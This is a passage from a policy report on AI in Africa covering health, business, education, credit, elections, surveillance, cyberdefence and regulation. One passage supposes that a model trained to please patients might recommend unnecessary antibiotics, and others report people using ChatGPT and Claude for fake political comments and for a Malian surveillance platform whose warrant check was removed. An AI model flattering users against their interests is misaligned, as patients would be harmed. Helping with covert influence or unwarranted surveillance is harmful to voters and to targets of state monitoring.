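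This disagreement also affects how to interpret the Nairobi results. The physicians judged errors from records, so some of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote down rather than the care they gave. Korom and colleagues also had AI models grade the records, and GPT-4.1's grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades.

The Kano study also has limits. It covers two private clinics in the dry season, when malaria is less common, and the health workers knew that a doctor would treat every patient.

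Models do much better on written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan study in which models outscored local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The models' scores fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 points when the cases were in Kinyarwanda. But a written case contains the important facts, while a health worker has to find them by asking questions and examining the patient. When Abaluck's team gave the model the doctor's observations instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved, but most of the gap remained.

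Doctors are scarce, so the alternative to AI advice is often no advice. Nigeria has 1.83 skilled health workers per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 recommended by the World Health Organization, according to *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*. Even a modest improvement would be valuable, but the workers with the least supervision may find it hardest to recognise bad advice.

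### Business advice that helped some Kenyans and hurt others

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which 322 Kenyan entrepreneurs got an AI business adviser on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4, and another 318 got a standard business guide. The participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had finished college. Most sold food or clothes, farmed, or worked in IT. One coffee seller asked the adviser how to politely refuse credit to customers who never paid.

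After the trial began, monthly profits averaged about 26,000 Kenyan shillings both among people who had the adviser and in the comparison group. But profits became more unequal among those who had it. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely figures vary around the average, was 22% higher than in the comparison group, although it had been about the same in both groups before the trial.

Otis and colleagues then split the participants by whether they had been doing better or worse than the median before the trial. They found that the stronger half did about 15% better with the adviser and the weaker half about 8% worse. These gains and losses partly cancel out in an average over everyone.

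The weaker half's losses are more certain than the stronger half's gains. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.02 for the losses and 0.09 for the gains, according to Otis and colleagues' appendix. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the adviser had none. The results come from surveys of the owners over a few months, so they don't show whether the gap lasted.

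The two halves asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. Some common generic advice, such as cutting prices, can backfire. If a trader buys a shirt for 800 shillings and sells it for 1,000, a 10% discount halves her profit from 200 shillings to 100, so she has to sell twice as many shirts to earn the same amount. A trader who knows her customers may see that they won't buy that many and choose a different suggestion.

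MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* attributes the losses to weaker performers' lack of judgement. That is plausible, but poor earlier results may also reflect a bad location or too little cash, which would make even good advice hard to carry out. The effect was not detectably different for people who already used ChatGPT every week, so inexperience with chatbots does not seem to explain the losses.

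### AI tutoring with a teacher in the room

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a six-week after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria. First-year students at public senior secondary schools practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. According to ICTworks, teachers opened each session with a suggested prompt, helped the students as they worked, and led a short discussion at the end.

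The programme raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. On the full test, which also covered AI and digital skills, the gain was 0.31. Participants had just spent six weeks using an AI tool, so the English result is the better measure of what they learned at school.

The World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* equates the larger gain with 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling, which implies that students normally gain only about 0.16 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. By the same conversion, the English gain is worth 1.1 to 1.5 years. That is still impressive for six weeks, but the number of years is high partly because students usually learn so little in a year. The conversion also doesn't mean that students covered two years of the curriculum.

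The trial measured the combined effect of extra practice, teacher attention and Copilot, so the gain can't be credited to the chatbot alone unless the comparison students got equally good extra lessons without AI. A school repeating the programme would need committed teachers as well as devices, electricity and an internet connection. In December 2025 a World Bank team confirmed that the researchers' code reproduces their results. This rules out some calculation errors, but it does not show that the programme would work in another state or for a full school year.

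### How people fit AI into their work

*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) draws on 2023 interviews with 27 people from 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Most dealt directly with clients, so a clumsy AI-written message could lose them business. Because all the businesses had recently used generative AI, the study cannot show how common its use is.

In other interviews in Nairobi that year, several Kiswahili speakers said they used their devices in English because the Kiswahili they found online was too formal. In a 2024 survey, 27 user-experience researchers in six African countries also usually chose English for language models. Switching to English avoids many translation errors, but it works only for people who read and write it well. The college graduates in the business trial could probably switch more easily than most Kenyan traders.

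### Similar models, different institutions

The later Penda trial, the business trial and the school trial all used models from the GPT-4 family, and newer models may well give better advice. But the results also depended on the people around the model. The students had a teacher in the room and Penda's clinicians had an employer that tracked their alerts, while the entrepreneurs had to judge the advice on their own.

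The trials involved such different tasks that comparing them can't show how much supervision helps. Penda's rollout is better evidence because the tool and the clinics stayed largely the same. The reduction in treatment errors there grew from 4% to 13% after coaching began, though faster software and more practice may explain some of the improvement.

In Gabriel's terms, the business adviser was aligned with its users' instructions, but not with the interests of the weaker half. An evaluator who read only its answers would have missed the problem, because the stronger half got similar advice. This is an example of deployment risk, and a human mentor who helps owners choose among the suggestions might remedy it.

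Users' approval is also an unreliable sign that a system serves them. The health workers in Kano praised advice that doctors found barely useful. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of Penda's patients who were given inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because the first group got the drugs they wanted. A developer who trained a model to please such patients might teach it to recommend unnecessary antibiotics.

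A clinic can guard against bad advice from an AI model by checking it against laboratory tests and patients' later health. But these checks protect patients only if the clinic's managers want them to get the right treatment. Some clinics earn money from the medicines they sell, so their managers might prefer a model that recommends more medicine.

### Loans and identity for people without records

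A credit-scoring model uses past loans to predict who will repay a new one, so it has little data on a market trader who has never had a formal loan. Mobile-money records could help her get a loan that a bank would have refused, but they won't help much if she shares a phone. A lender only sees whether people repay if it lends to them, so it may never learn that it was wrong to reject her and may keep rejecting her.

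High overall accuracy can hide this problem too. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 800 of them have formal records. If the model predicts correctly for 90% of those 800 and for 60% of the other 200, its overall accuracy is 84%. A regulator who saw only that number would not know that the model was wrong about two in five people without records.

These warnings are plausible, but the African evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence from clinics. Segun and colleagues' South African lending case is only an anecdote, and Orembo's example has no figures. A useful trial would randomly assign applicants to different scoring methods and track their debts as well as their approvals, because a loan can harm someone who cannot repay it.

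Digital identity systems can exclude people at two points. Someone without a birth certificate may be unable to register, and someone who has registered may later fail a fingerprint or face check. The software compares a new scan with the stored one and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. Requiring a closer match stops more impostors but also rejects more legitimate users.

Suppose a million people must pass a fingerprint check every month to collect a grant, and 1% of the checks wrongly fail. If the failures are random, about 11% of people miss at least one payment in a year, but almost everyone gets most of their money. The error rate is still 1% if the same 10,000 people fail every month, perhaps because manual work has worn down their fingerprints, but those people get nothing all year.

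In January 2020 Kenya's High Court, ruling on the Nubian Rights Forum's lawsuit, allowed the national identity scheme to continue only if the government first put a proper regulatory framework in place. The case does not show how many people such a system excludes. To learn how many lose services, officials would have to record every failed registration and identity check, and find out whether the person eventually got through. A clerk with the authority to accept another proof of identity could pay a grant the same day to someone whose check failed.

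## How does AI affect elections, policing and conflict in Africa?

Campaigners, police forces and armies may use AI to mislead, watch or attack people, so a system that works well can do more harm than one that fails. Companies and researchers have documented many such attempts in Africa but know much less about their effects, especially on voters.

### Fake supporters in Ghana

Before Ghana's presidential election in December 2024, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts used to write articles and comments supporting the vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, and criticising his opponent, John Mahama. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) links the work to DigitSol, a company with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. The operation's main website was presented as the site of a youth initiative called Empowering Ghana, but listed a street address in Australia.

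The operators would ask ChatGPT for 30 short comments praising one of Bawumia's policies, then post all 30 from a single account. Many posts on the initiative's Instagram page had 30 to 32 comments, all favourable, and OpenAI thinks real people probably wrote no more than two per post. The page had about 900,000 followers, but 54% of them also followed the same account about Australian legislation, so many were probably fake. On X the initiative had only 1,535 followers.

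*Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* (Dimitriadis, 2024) reported that 171 fake X accounts used ChatGPT to promote Bawumia's party. OpenAI banned accounts in Rwanda that produced partisan posts before the country's 2024 election, following a lead from researchers at Clemson University (OpenAI, *Rwandan election content*, 2024).

### Fifty posts at a time in Kenya

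In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes one person who used Claude to write Kenyan political posts in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others said the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The person also used this method to advertise shops. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, though it considers a link to the ruling coalition plausible.

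AI seems to have changed the cost of paid online attacks more than their nature. Researchers were already studying such attacks by Kenyan influencers in 2021, according to DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024). During the 2024 protests against a tax bill, X accounts posted near-identical messages with images that appeared to be AI-generated. DFRLab connected more than 50 of the accounts to what looked like a campaign by a marketing firm that hires influencers. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) treats these posts as AI use by the state, but a marketing firm's involvement doesn't show who paid the firm.

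Protesters used AI too. Developers built a chatbot that explained the 300-page bill clause by clause, and activists used AI translation to reach rural audiences. A deepfake of President Ruto saying he had failed to rule the country also went viral.

### What investigators know about voters

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Content in Category One stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

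| Main target | Who ran it | What they made with AI | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | One person with a marketing business | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| Ghana | Linked to a commercial company | Articles, posts and comments | Two |
| Several countries, including the Democratic Republic of Congo | A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking operator linked to Russian intelligence | News scripts for a radio station | Four |

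The operation in the Central African Republic went furthest because it had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, that broadcast its material every day. The operator also used Claude to write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude refused when the operator asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

The scale measures how widely content spreads. None of these investigations compared people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't, so they can't establish whether the posts changed anyone's vote or kept anyone from voting. Anthropic says the Kenyan posts failed to influence any real people, but a measure of circulation can't support that claim. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because an AI company sees only what people do with its own models and has no record of what someone does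 with an open-weight model on a private computer.

Claims of larger effects are weakly supported. Segun and colleagues write that AI-altered audio and social media bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. Judging by its title, the BBC article they cite for this is about false claims over academic qualifications.

### Preparing for the 2027 elections

In October 2026 a Kenyan government committee gave agencies until six months before the 2027 election to have deepfake detection tools and a tested procedure for confirming fakes and telling the public. The committee called deepfakes and synthetic audio "the primary threat vector for 2027", according to Radio Generation's *Government sets deadline for election deepfake detection as 2027 polls near* (2026). The electoral commission is also setting up a desk to counter disinformation and plans to work with social media platforms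 to remove harmful content, allAfrica reports.

People might not believe even an accurate detector if they distrust the officials reporting its results. Musalia Mudavadi, who chairs the committee, is the prime cabinet secretary, so the current government oversees the plan for an election in which voters will judge its record. If officials declared an embarrassing recording of a minister fake, opposition supporters would have reason to doubt them. A trusted court could settle the dispute, but perhaps not before the vote.

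Kenya's electoral commission also has an agreement with media organisations that includes streaming results from polling stations to the national tallying centre (Radio Generation's *IEBC Chairperson calls on media to combat election propaganda* (2026)). This measure depends less on trust, because if journalists can add up the results themselves, a fake recording about rigged totals is easier to disprove.

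Nigeria has less time to prepare, since its first vote is on 16 January 2027. Its electoral commission fears that someone will use a deepfake to announce a postponement on the eve of the vote, when candidates and journalists would have little time to respond (Ajayi (2026), in *2027*). The commission wants to debunk viral falsehoods within minutes and has an agreement with TikTok. Its chairman thinks public warnings about deepfakes are useful but not enough.

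AI may not be the greatest danger to either election, since gangs can keep people from voting without it. The Kenyan committee that ordered the detection tools also cited an index that put the probability of some electoral violence at 84.1%, and noted findings that politicians had mobilised, financed and deployed about nine in ten organised criminal gangs. Capital FM reports that researchers identified 17 major coordinated disinformation campaigns in Kenya in 2025, but doesn't say how many used AI.

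### Facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Facial recognition cameras match faces much as identity checks do, but they compare each passer-by with a whole watchlist and alert an officer to any close match. In a hypothetical city, cameras scan 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are wanted. The software spots nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. More than nine in ten alerts are wrong, even though the software rarely misjudges a face.

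Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police say their cameras have helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. The paper cites a 2020 article that names the Chinese company Huawei as the supplier and says police used the system against dissent after anti-government protests. The police figure could include many dangerous criminals, but it doesn't show how many people the software misidentified, how many went on trial, or how many had only protested.

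The paper reports that activists in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, worry that the state could use the city's facial recognition cameras for surveillance and restrict digital rights. It documents no abuse there, and names neither the cameras' supplier nor anyone they have harmed.

More accurate software would protect people from mistaken arrest, but it would also find more of the protesters on a watchlist. Protecting those protesters depends on who decides which names go on the list. A person arrested after a false match also needs a judge who will ask the police for other evidence. Where courts rarely challenge the police, that person can be detained for weeks instead of an hour.

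### A surveillance platform in Mali

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Mali, where the law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. Anthropic reports that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards.

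The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match individuals against the national biometric registry. Another component uses a language model to write an intelligence file on any phone number. The consultant removed the warrant requirement from that component at the operator's request.

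Anthropic banned the account, but the intelligence service had already deployed the platform with a language model on its own computers, so the ban didn't shut it down. Nor could the ban restore the warrant check, which only a Malian authority could do. The report doesn't identify the platform's targets. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented detentions and abductions of journalists and opposition figures by Malian security services, which makes the activists' fears elsewhere more reasonable.

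### Hate speech during the Tigray war

The war between Ethiopia's federal government and forces from the northern region of Tigray lasted from November 2020 to November 2022. Segun and colleagues say deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the war. Generated text probably did not play a large role, since ChatGPT was released only after the peace agreement.

The claim before Kenya's High Court, that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred, is more plausible. Social media platforms use AI both to rank posts and to moderate them. A ranking system predicts which posts will get reactions and shows those posts to more people. It can learn much of this from clicks and comments, without interpreting the language. A moderation system has to recognise a threat from its words, so it needs examples in Amharic or Tigrinya. A platform can therefore spread a threat that its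 moderation system fails to detect.

Human moderators can fill this gap only if the company employs enough people who read the language and know the local insults. They also need time and support, which moderators in Nairobi say they lacked. The court has not yet decided whether Facebook was at fault. Politicians, armed groups and the fighting itself also spread hatred, so even a ruling against Facebook would not by itself show how much of the violence Facebook caused.

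Moderation can also wrongly flag legitimate content. Nerima Wako, who runs the Kenyan civic group Siasa Place, says platforms have flagged voter education material while hate speech kept circulating, according to The Standard's *Defending information integrity in a digital democracy*. She gave no count of such cases.

AI-generated propaganda has since become part of African conflicts. The French agency's fake news sites carried 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, typically supporting the Congolese government on mineral deals and tensions with Rwanda. On one day in September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes. Most of the network's articles drew little engagement.

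### Drones and autonomous weapons

A drone can fly itself while a person chooses its targets, but a fully autonomous weapon would select and attack targets without human involvement. Tombe and Kilungu say that forces in Libya used a fully autonomous drone, the Kargu-2, in 2020. Even if the Kargu-2 can attack on its own, that doesn't prove it did so in a particular strike there.

They acknowledge that semi-autonomous drones are more common in Africa. Ethiopia used the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 in Tigray, and Mali used it against separatists in Kidal in 2024. In Sudan, the army and the rival Rapid Support Forces have used drones against each other and against civilians. A treaty that covered only weapons that choose their own targets would not apply to most of these attacks.

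Autonomy could still make such attacks harder to punish. If a drone hit a market, investigators would need to know whether a commander or the software chose the target, but the army and the manufacturer would hold the records. Without a court that could demand those records, the army and the manufacturer could blame each other.

African policymakers take autonomous weapons seriously but debate them largely in private, according to Tombe and Kilungu. The two researchers want the African Union to take part in UN talks, where support is growing for banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. A joint African position may be difficult to reach because some governments already rely on drones in their own wars, and Ethiopia and Nigeria are working together to make them.

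### Who gets AI tools for cyberdefence?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, lets defenders repair their software before attackers get similar tools. The launch partners listed on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page include Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco.

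Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by customer numbers, applied for access and was in talks with Anthropic that month. Most of the country's other big banks were outside the programme (TechCentral's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert*). Head Topics' *Major South African bank deploying AI-powered super agents* reports that Absa had also spoken to Anthropic and to members of the programme, but not that the bank received the model.

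In June, Anthropic added about 150 unnamed organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries, none of them African. The list is incomplete, so an African organisation could be among the others, but there is no public confirmation that any African bank or government got early access. Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic in September. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications. Such a framework doesn't in itself provide access to a restricted model.

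African organisations can still benefit indirectly. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and when a software company repairs its product, a bank in Nairobi can install the same update as one in New York. These updates don't fix software that the bank or a ministry wrote for itself. To check that software, they can use weaker public models, and Absa plans to have AI agents scan its systems. Access to the strongest models can also depend on US policy. In 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

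Many attacks exploit simpler weaknesses. The Russia-linked operators who took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency used stolen login details to enter its remote-access system, then took over the server that managed the agency's accounts. None of the operations in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique, so installing software updates promptly and strengthening login checks would still have helped.

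AI mainly made the attacks faster, and some took only two to three hours. An agency with nobody on duty at night might not discover the theft of its records until the next morning. If no regulator or court made the agency disclose the theft, the people in those records might first hear of it when someone borrowed money in their names.

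## What AI rules have African governments made, and can they enforce them?

African governments have written many AI strategies and drafts, but most of the rules people can rely on today come from data protection laws. A Kenyan Senate committee wants to drop the country's AI bill, one of the most detailed on the continent. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy after 16 days because it cited sources that don't exist.

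### The African Union's strategy and the Kigali declaration

The African Union (2025) says its Executive Council adopted the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. According to Capital FM, the first phase runs from 2025 to 2026, and a midterm review follows in 2027. The strategy guides governments but doesn't bind them, whereas the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it.

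The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence is dated 4 April 2025 in Kigali, Rwanda, according to the text reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its 54 signatories are 52 states, the African Union, and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital technology. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are not listed, and no reason is given. Two other accounts differ from this text. Owili, in *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*, counts 54 African countries as signatories. An iAfrica article dates the declaration to 2024 and says Tanzania and Western Sahara abstained.

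The signatories promise to support national AI policies that fit the African Union's strategy, but they set no deadline and assign no one to check that they follow through.

The declaration also promises a $60 billion Africa AI Fund but doesn't specify who will contribute or when. It endorses an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's steering committee, though The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) describes this endorsement as "in principle". In 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative, whose name suggests a much smaller target, and the East African Community adopted a regional AI fund, according to iAfrica (2026).

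### What Kenya's AI bill would do

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in February 2026, would create an AI Commissioner who could inspect systems, demand information, summon witnesses and impose fines. The Commissioner would also sort AI systems into four classes, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026).

| Risk class | What it covers | Main rule |
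|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Systems that pose severe threats | Operating one is a crime, unless regulations allow it |
| High | Systems used in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment or public administration | The provider and user must assess risks and effects on human rights first, and the system goes on a public register |
| Limited | Systems with moderate risks | General duty to disclose what the system does and how automated it is |
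| Minimal | Systems with negligible risks | The same general duty |

Under these rules, a system that a ministry used to recheck welfare grants with a model would be high-risk. The ministry would have to assess the risks in advance, and the Commissioner would review the assessment. According to iAfrica's *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes*, a family that lost its grant could ask for a person to review the decision and could challenge the result. This would provide the appeal that was missing from Orembo's example of an automated welfare system.

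The Commissioner would be less independent than the bill suggests. The president could remove the Commissioner for incompetence or misconduct on the recommendation of the cabinet secretary, the minister responsible. The same minister would write the detailed criteria for the risk classes and could make regulations that allow even systems in the unacceptable class. A government might therefore exempt its own surveillance system without a new act of parliament. The Commissioner's office could also accept gifts and donations, and Parliament's summary doesn't mention a ban on money from companies the office would regulate.

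**Synthetic media.** The bill would make it a crime to create or share AI-generated content that uses someone's image, voice or likeness without their explicit consent, if the content causes or is likely to cause harm, misinformation, defamation or a breach of privacy. The maximum penalty is a fine of 5 million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both.

This would give a woman targeted by a sexual deepfake clear grounds for a complaint. But "likely to cause misinformation" could cover much political satire. The deepfake of President Ruto from the 2024 protests might well qualify, and Parliament's summary lists no exception for jokes or criticism.

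The fine could also close a Nairobi start-up but would have little effect on Meta. The threat of prison may be a stronger deterrent, because directors who knew of an offence and didn't take proper care to prevent it would be guilty too. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that fines could reach a percentage of a company's turnover, which would solve the problem of scale, but Parliament's summary doesn't mention them.

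### Why a committee wants to drop the bill

In The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained*, Nyamu argues that Kenyans "can't be consumers of AI without regulating it". Risper Onyango, a privacy expert quoted in the same article, objects that the bill sets penalties without helping anyone innovate and that one document cannot cover every sector.

The Senate's technology committee agreed with the critics in October. It feared that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant paperwork would drive out local developers. Ngugi thinks the fear is justified, because Kenya's AI sector is mostly start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have little money for lawyers. However, the committee could have lowered the penalties for small companies and kept the duties on ministries, since the concern about start-ups doesn't apply to public bodies such as a county government that buys software to select patients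 or pupils.

A Kenyan Senate committee has recommended that AI legislation wait for a national AI policy, according to Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026). The recommendation does not formally end the bill. Mzalendo's bill tracker entry, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), lists it at second reading with no recorded vote.

Kenya's courts are also putting pressure on the government. Three petitioners in Kirinyaga County argue that the lack of an AI policy and law violates the constitution (Nation's *Case seeking to compel State to develop AI framework certified urgent*). In February 2026 the High Court treated the case as urgent but refused to halt the state's use of AI without first hearing the state's side (Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya*, 2026). The government already has an AI strategy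 for 2025 to 2030 and now has a draft national policy. It faces a High Court deadline of 13 May 2027, about three months before the election. If the policy arrives without a law, someone wrongly refused a loan by software will gain no new rights.

### South Africa's invented references

South Africa's government published its draft National AI Policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. The news outlet News24 then found that several academic journals in the reference list were fictitious. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy (SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026)). The formal notice followed on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

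Malatsi later explained that his office had examined the substance and assumed the references were sound. In iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, he says that using AI to draft documents is unethical only when nobody declares it. Declaring it would not have been enough here, because the references could still be false and somebody would still have to check them.

The withdrawal has cost South Africa at least a year:

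- **May 2026:** Malatsi appointed a panel of seven experts, chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman. His department told Parliament it aimed to bring a new draft to Cabinet in November.
- **September:** Malatsi moved the target to the end of the financial year, in March 2027.
- **30 November:** This was the drafting team's deadline for sending the new text to the minister.
- **March 2027:** Cabinet may approve the draft, but only for publication. Public comments and a second Cabinet decision would still follow, and the department has given no date for the end of the process.

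Malisa-van der Walt (2026), in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy*, criticises leaving the redraft to seven chosen experts. The department later said that the experts advise and officials do the writing. iAfrica's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* lists the Presidency and the State Security Agency among the bodies on the drafting team. This may improve the checking, but it also lets an intelligence agency help write rules that could limit surveillance, and the public won't see the draft until afterwards.

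The World Bank left South Africa off a map of economies with a national AI strategy because of the withdrawal. The withdrawal had little legal effect, since the country's data protection law continued to apply unchanged.

### Nigeria and Egypt

Nigeria has begun drafting an AI law, but its strongest action against a technology company so far relied on existing law. In July 2024 Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of Nigerian users and their data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, so Meta would lose far more by leaving it than by leaving most other African countries. A smaller country with the same law might not risk such a fine.

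Egypt has focused on directing AI development centrally. It adopted a national strategy in July 2021 and put a National Council for Artificial Intelligence in charge of overseeing it across government, according to *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* (Sidney, 2026). In 2026 it launched its own language model, Karnak, which a South African official cited as evidence that other countries in the region were moving faster. Such a council can keep ministries from working against each other, but it does not by itself give Egyptians a way to contest automated decisions.

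Governments can also launch a strategy before the institutions in it exist. Zimbabwe launched its AI strategy in 2026, but none of the bodies it proposes was operating when the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, and France's development agency examined it. According to iAfrica, their report warns that governments are writing strategies faster than they are building the institutions to carry them out.

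### How data protection law already covers automated decisions

According to the Lawyers Hub report, about 45 African countries have data protection laws, and 39 have a working authority to apply them, up from fewer than ten in 2015. Several of these laws limit decisions that software makes alone. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) restricts such decisions when they rely on profiling and have legal or similarly serious effects (iAfrica's *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*). Kenya's 2019 act and Nigeria's 2023 act contain similar provisions.

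Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan to a market trader in Soweto. To find out whether section 71 of POPIA protects her, a lawyer would ask four questions:

1. **Did the software decide alone?** If a loan officer weighed the application and could have approved it, the section does not apply.
2. **Did it use her personal information to profile her?** A credit score is a profile, so the answer is yes.
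3. **Does the refusal have legal consequences or affect her substantially?** It probably does if she needs the money to buy stock.
4. **Does an exception apply?** The act lets a company make automated decisions in connection with a contract if it takes suitable measures to protect the person. These include giving her a chance to respond and enough information about the logic behind the decision to do so.

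The lender can therefore keep its software, but it has to explain the refusal and listen to her reply. She might point out that the model had no record of her mobile-money income.

The first question leaves a large gap. A lender could employ a clerk to confirm 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. The lender would say a person had decided, and the trader would have to show that the clerk's approval was a formality. She may not know that software was involved. Maha Jouini, an AI governance expert, told Capital FM that the test of any AI framework is whether it protects "the person with the least power". POPIA's rule gives the trader a good argument, but she needs to know about the rule and have someone to help her make her case.

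### Kenya's data commissioner in court

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner is one of the continent's more active regulators, but the High Court has questioned its power to award compensation. The office ordered a Nairobi healthcare business to pay 1.25 million shillings (about $10,000), and the court set the order aside. The ruling affects anyone who might seek compensation for an automated decision, though the case didn't involve one. Justice Francis Andayi found that the Data Protection Act lets the commissioner impose fines and order corrections but doesn't expressly allow awards of compensation. That power appears only in a regulation made under the act, which may go further than Parliament permitted (Kenyan Digest's *High Court Questions ODPC Power to Award Compensation, Sets Aside KSh1.25m Award*).

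The judge left the regulation in place until somebody challenges it directly, and earlier awards stand. In 2025 alone, people received more than 30 million shillings. If a later court strikes down the regulation, victims may have to sue for damages themselves, and not many will do that for a few thousand dollars.

Andayi also doubted that the same commissioner could fairly investigate, prosecute and decide a case. The AI bill has the same weakness. Its Commissioner would investigate complaints and issue fines, and could set up the body that hears appeals against those fines. If Parliament revives the bill, separating these jobs would make its fines easier to defend in court.

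Over six years the data commissioner's office handled more than 13,000 complaints, made 459 formal determinations and took 206 enforcement actions. It made roughly one determination for every 28 complaints, but some of the other complaints may have been settled or had no merit, so the ratio doesn't measure how many people the office failed. These figures suggest how much work an AI regulator could expect.

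### Eleven countries out of 41

Segun and colleagues give the widest measure of African government action on AI safety specifically. Of the 41 African states covered by the Global Index on Responsible AI, only 11 (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. The index left out 13 African countries, so the share for the whole continent could be anywhere between 20% and 44%, depending on what those countries were doing.

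The figure comes from the index's first edition, so it predates most of the drafts and bills of 2026. It also measures activity, not whether that activity made anyone safer. Low scores aren't unique to Africa, since the index found that most countries worldwide lacked mechanisms to protect human rights from AI.

### Is the problem "governance without power"?

Sidney rejects the usual story that Africa lags behind on AI rules. He argues that data protection laws, procurement standards and limits on automated decisions already work as AI regulation, and that some are more explicit about automated decisions than American rules are. The real danger, he thinks, is "governance without power". By power he means leverage that forces companies to comply, and he names four main sources of it:

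- access to a market the company wants;
- the amount that governments buy;
- control over infrastructure and data;
- the ability to audit companies and penalise them.

Meta's fine in Nigeria fits this account well. So does the moderators' case, because Kenya lost some of its power over Meta's future work when the company moved that work elsewhere.

South Africa and Kenya are evidence against Sidney's further claim that "the constraint is not design quality". South Africa failed to check its references, though no foreign company prevented it from doing so. Kenya's bill has design flaws that more bargaining power would not fix, including the vague deepfake offence and the minister's power to make exceptions. In both countries, the process broke down before the government had any rule to enforce against a company.

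His account also treats the state mainly as a protector. But Mali's intelligence service had enough leverage over its contractor to get the warrant check removed from its surveillance platform, and Mali had no court or regulator with leverage over the state. More power for governments would help a Malian journalist only if some of it went to judges and data protection authorities.

Sidney's remedy is more convincing than his diagnosis. He wants African countries to agree on basic rules for data and automated decisions, write them into shared purchasing requirements and bargain together. If one health ministry demands that a chatbot pass a safety test in Swahili, the supplier may decide the contract isn't worth the trouble. If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda all demand the same test, the supplier can run it once and sell in all three. These governments also compete for investment, though, and one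 may drop the requirement in the hope of getting the supplier's next office.

### Should African countries copy the EU AI Act?

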